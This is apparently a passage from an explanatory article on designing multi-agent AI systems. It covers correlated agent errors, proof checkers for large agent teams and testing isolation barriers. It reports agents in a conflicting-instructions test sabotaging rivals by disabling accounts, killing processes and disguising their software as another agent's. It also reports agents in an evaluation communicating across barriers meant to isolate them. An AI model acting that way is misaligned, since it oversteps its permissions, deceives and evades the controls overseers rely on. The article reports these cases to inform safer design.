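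Similar agents also make similar mistakes. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. That was harmless, but the same tendency caused problems when agents had to share a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Testing one agent won't reveal this problem, because a single agent that checks the queue 30 times a second causes little trouble.

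The most serious failures came from conflicting instructions. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, agents began to sabotage their rivals by disabling accounts, killing competing processes and disguising their own software as another agent's. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the test can't show how common that behaviour is. The results give builders a reason to give one component the authority to assign jobs, and to deny agents the permissions that would let them lock each other out.

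### Thousands of agents and one proof checker

Mathematicians can use far larger teams without trusting the agents in them, because a computer can check the proof. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

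A proof checker is an ordinary program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on which agent wrote a step, how confident the agent was or how many others agreed. A wrong step wastes computing time but can't become part of an accepted proof.

The checker's accuracy matters more as the number of agents grows. As a simplified example, suppose 10,000 agents each independently produce a complete proof, and each proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct. At least one correct proof is then almost certain, and about ten are likely. A perfect checker would reject the other 9,990, but a checking agent that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad proofs would let through about 100, so about ten in every eleven accepted proofs would be wrong. Adding agents wouldn't improve that ratio, because the numbers of good and bad proofs would grow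 in proportion.

Real agents' attempts aren't independent, and a wrong answer that several agents share can win a vote. A reliable external checker would reject that answer, so shared errors only make success less likely.

The design improves functional correctness and scalability, but it requires more computation and the work of writing proofs in a language that the checker can read. It can also reduce analysability. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, first appeared as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), long before anyone could have read it all.

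People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, and a checker can't settle disputes about credit, such as the one over the Navier–Stokes proof. Most software also lacks a complete specification of correct behavior. The repair team could use a program to prove that each accepted patch keeps the burner from exceeding a set temperature, and then add any number of patch writers without weakening that guarantee. But the program would also accept a patch that switches the heating off altogether, unless someone had added a rule against it.

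A checker also does not control what agents do while they search for an answer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during an evaluation found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A builder who relies on separate reviewers or closed test environments should therefore test the barriers as well as the agents, for instance by checking whether one agent can leave a file where another will find it.
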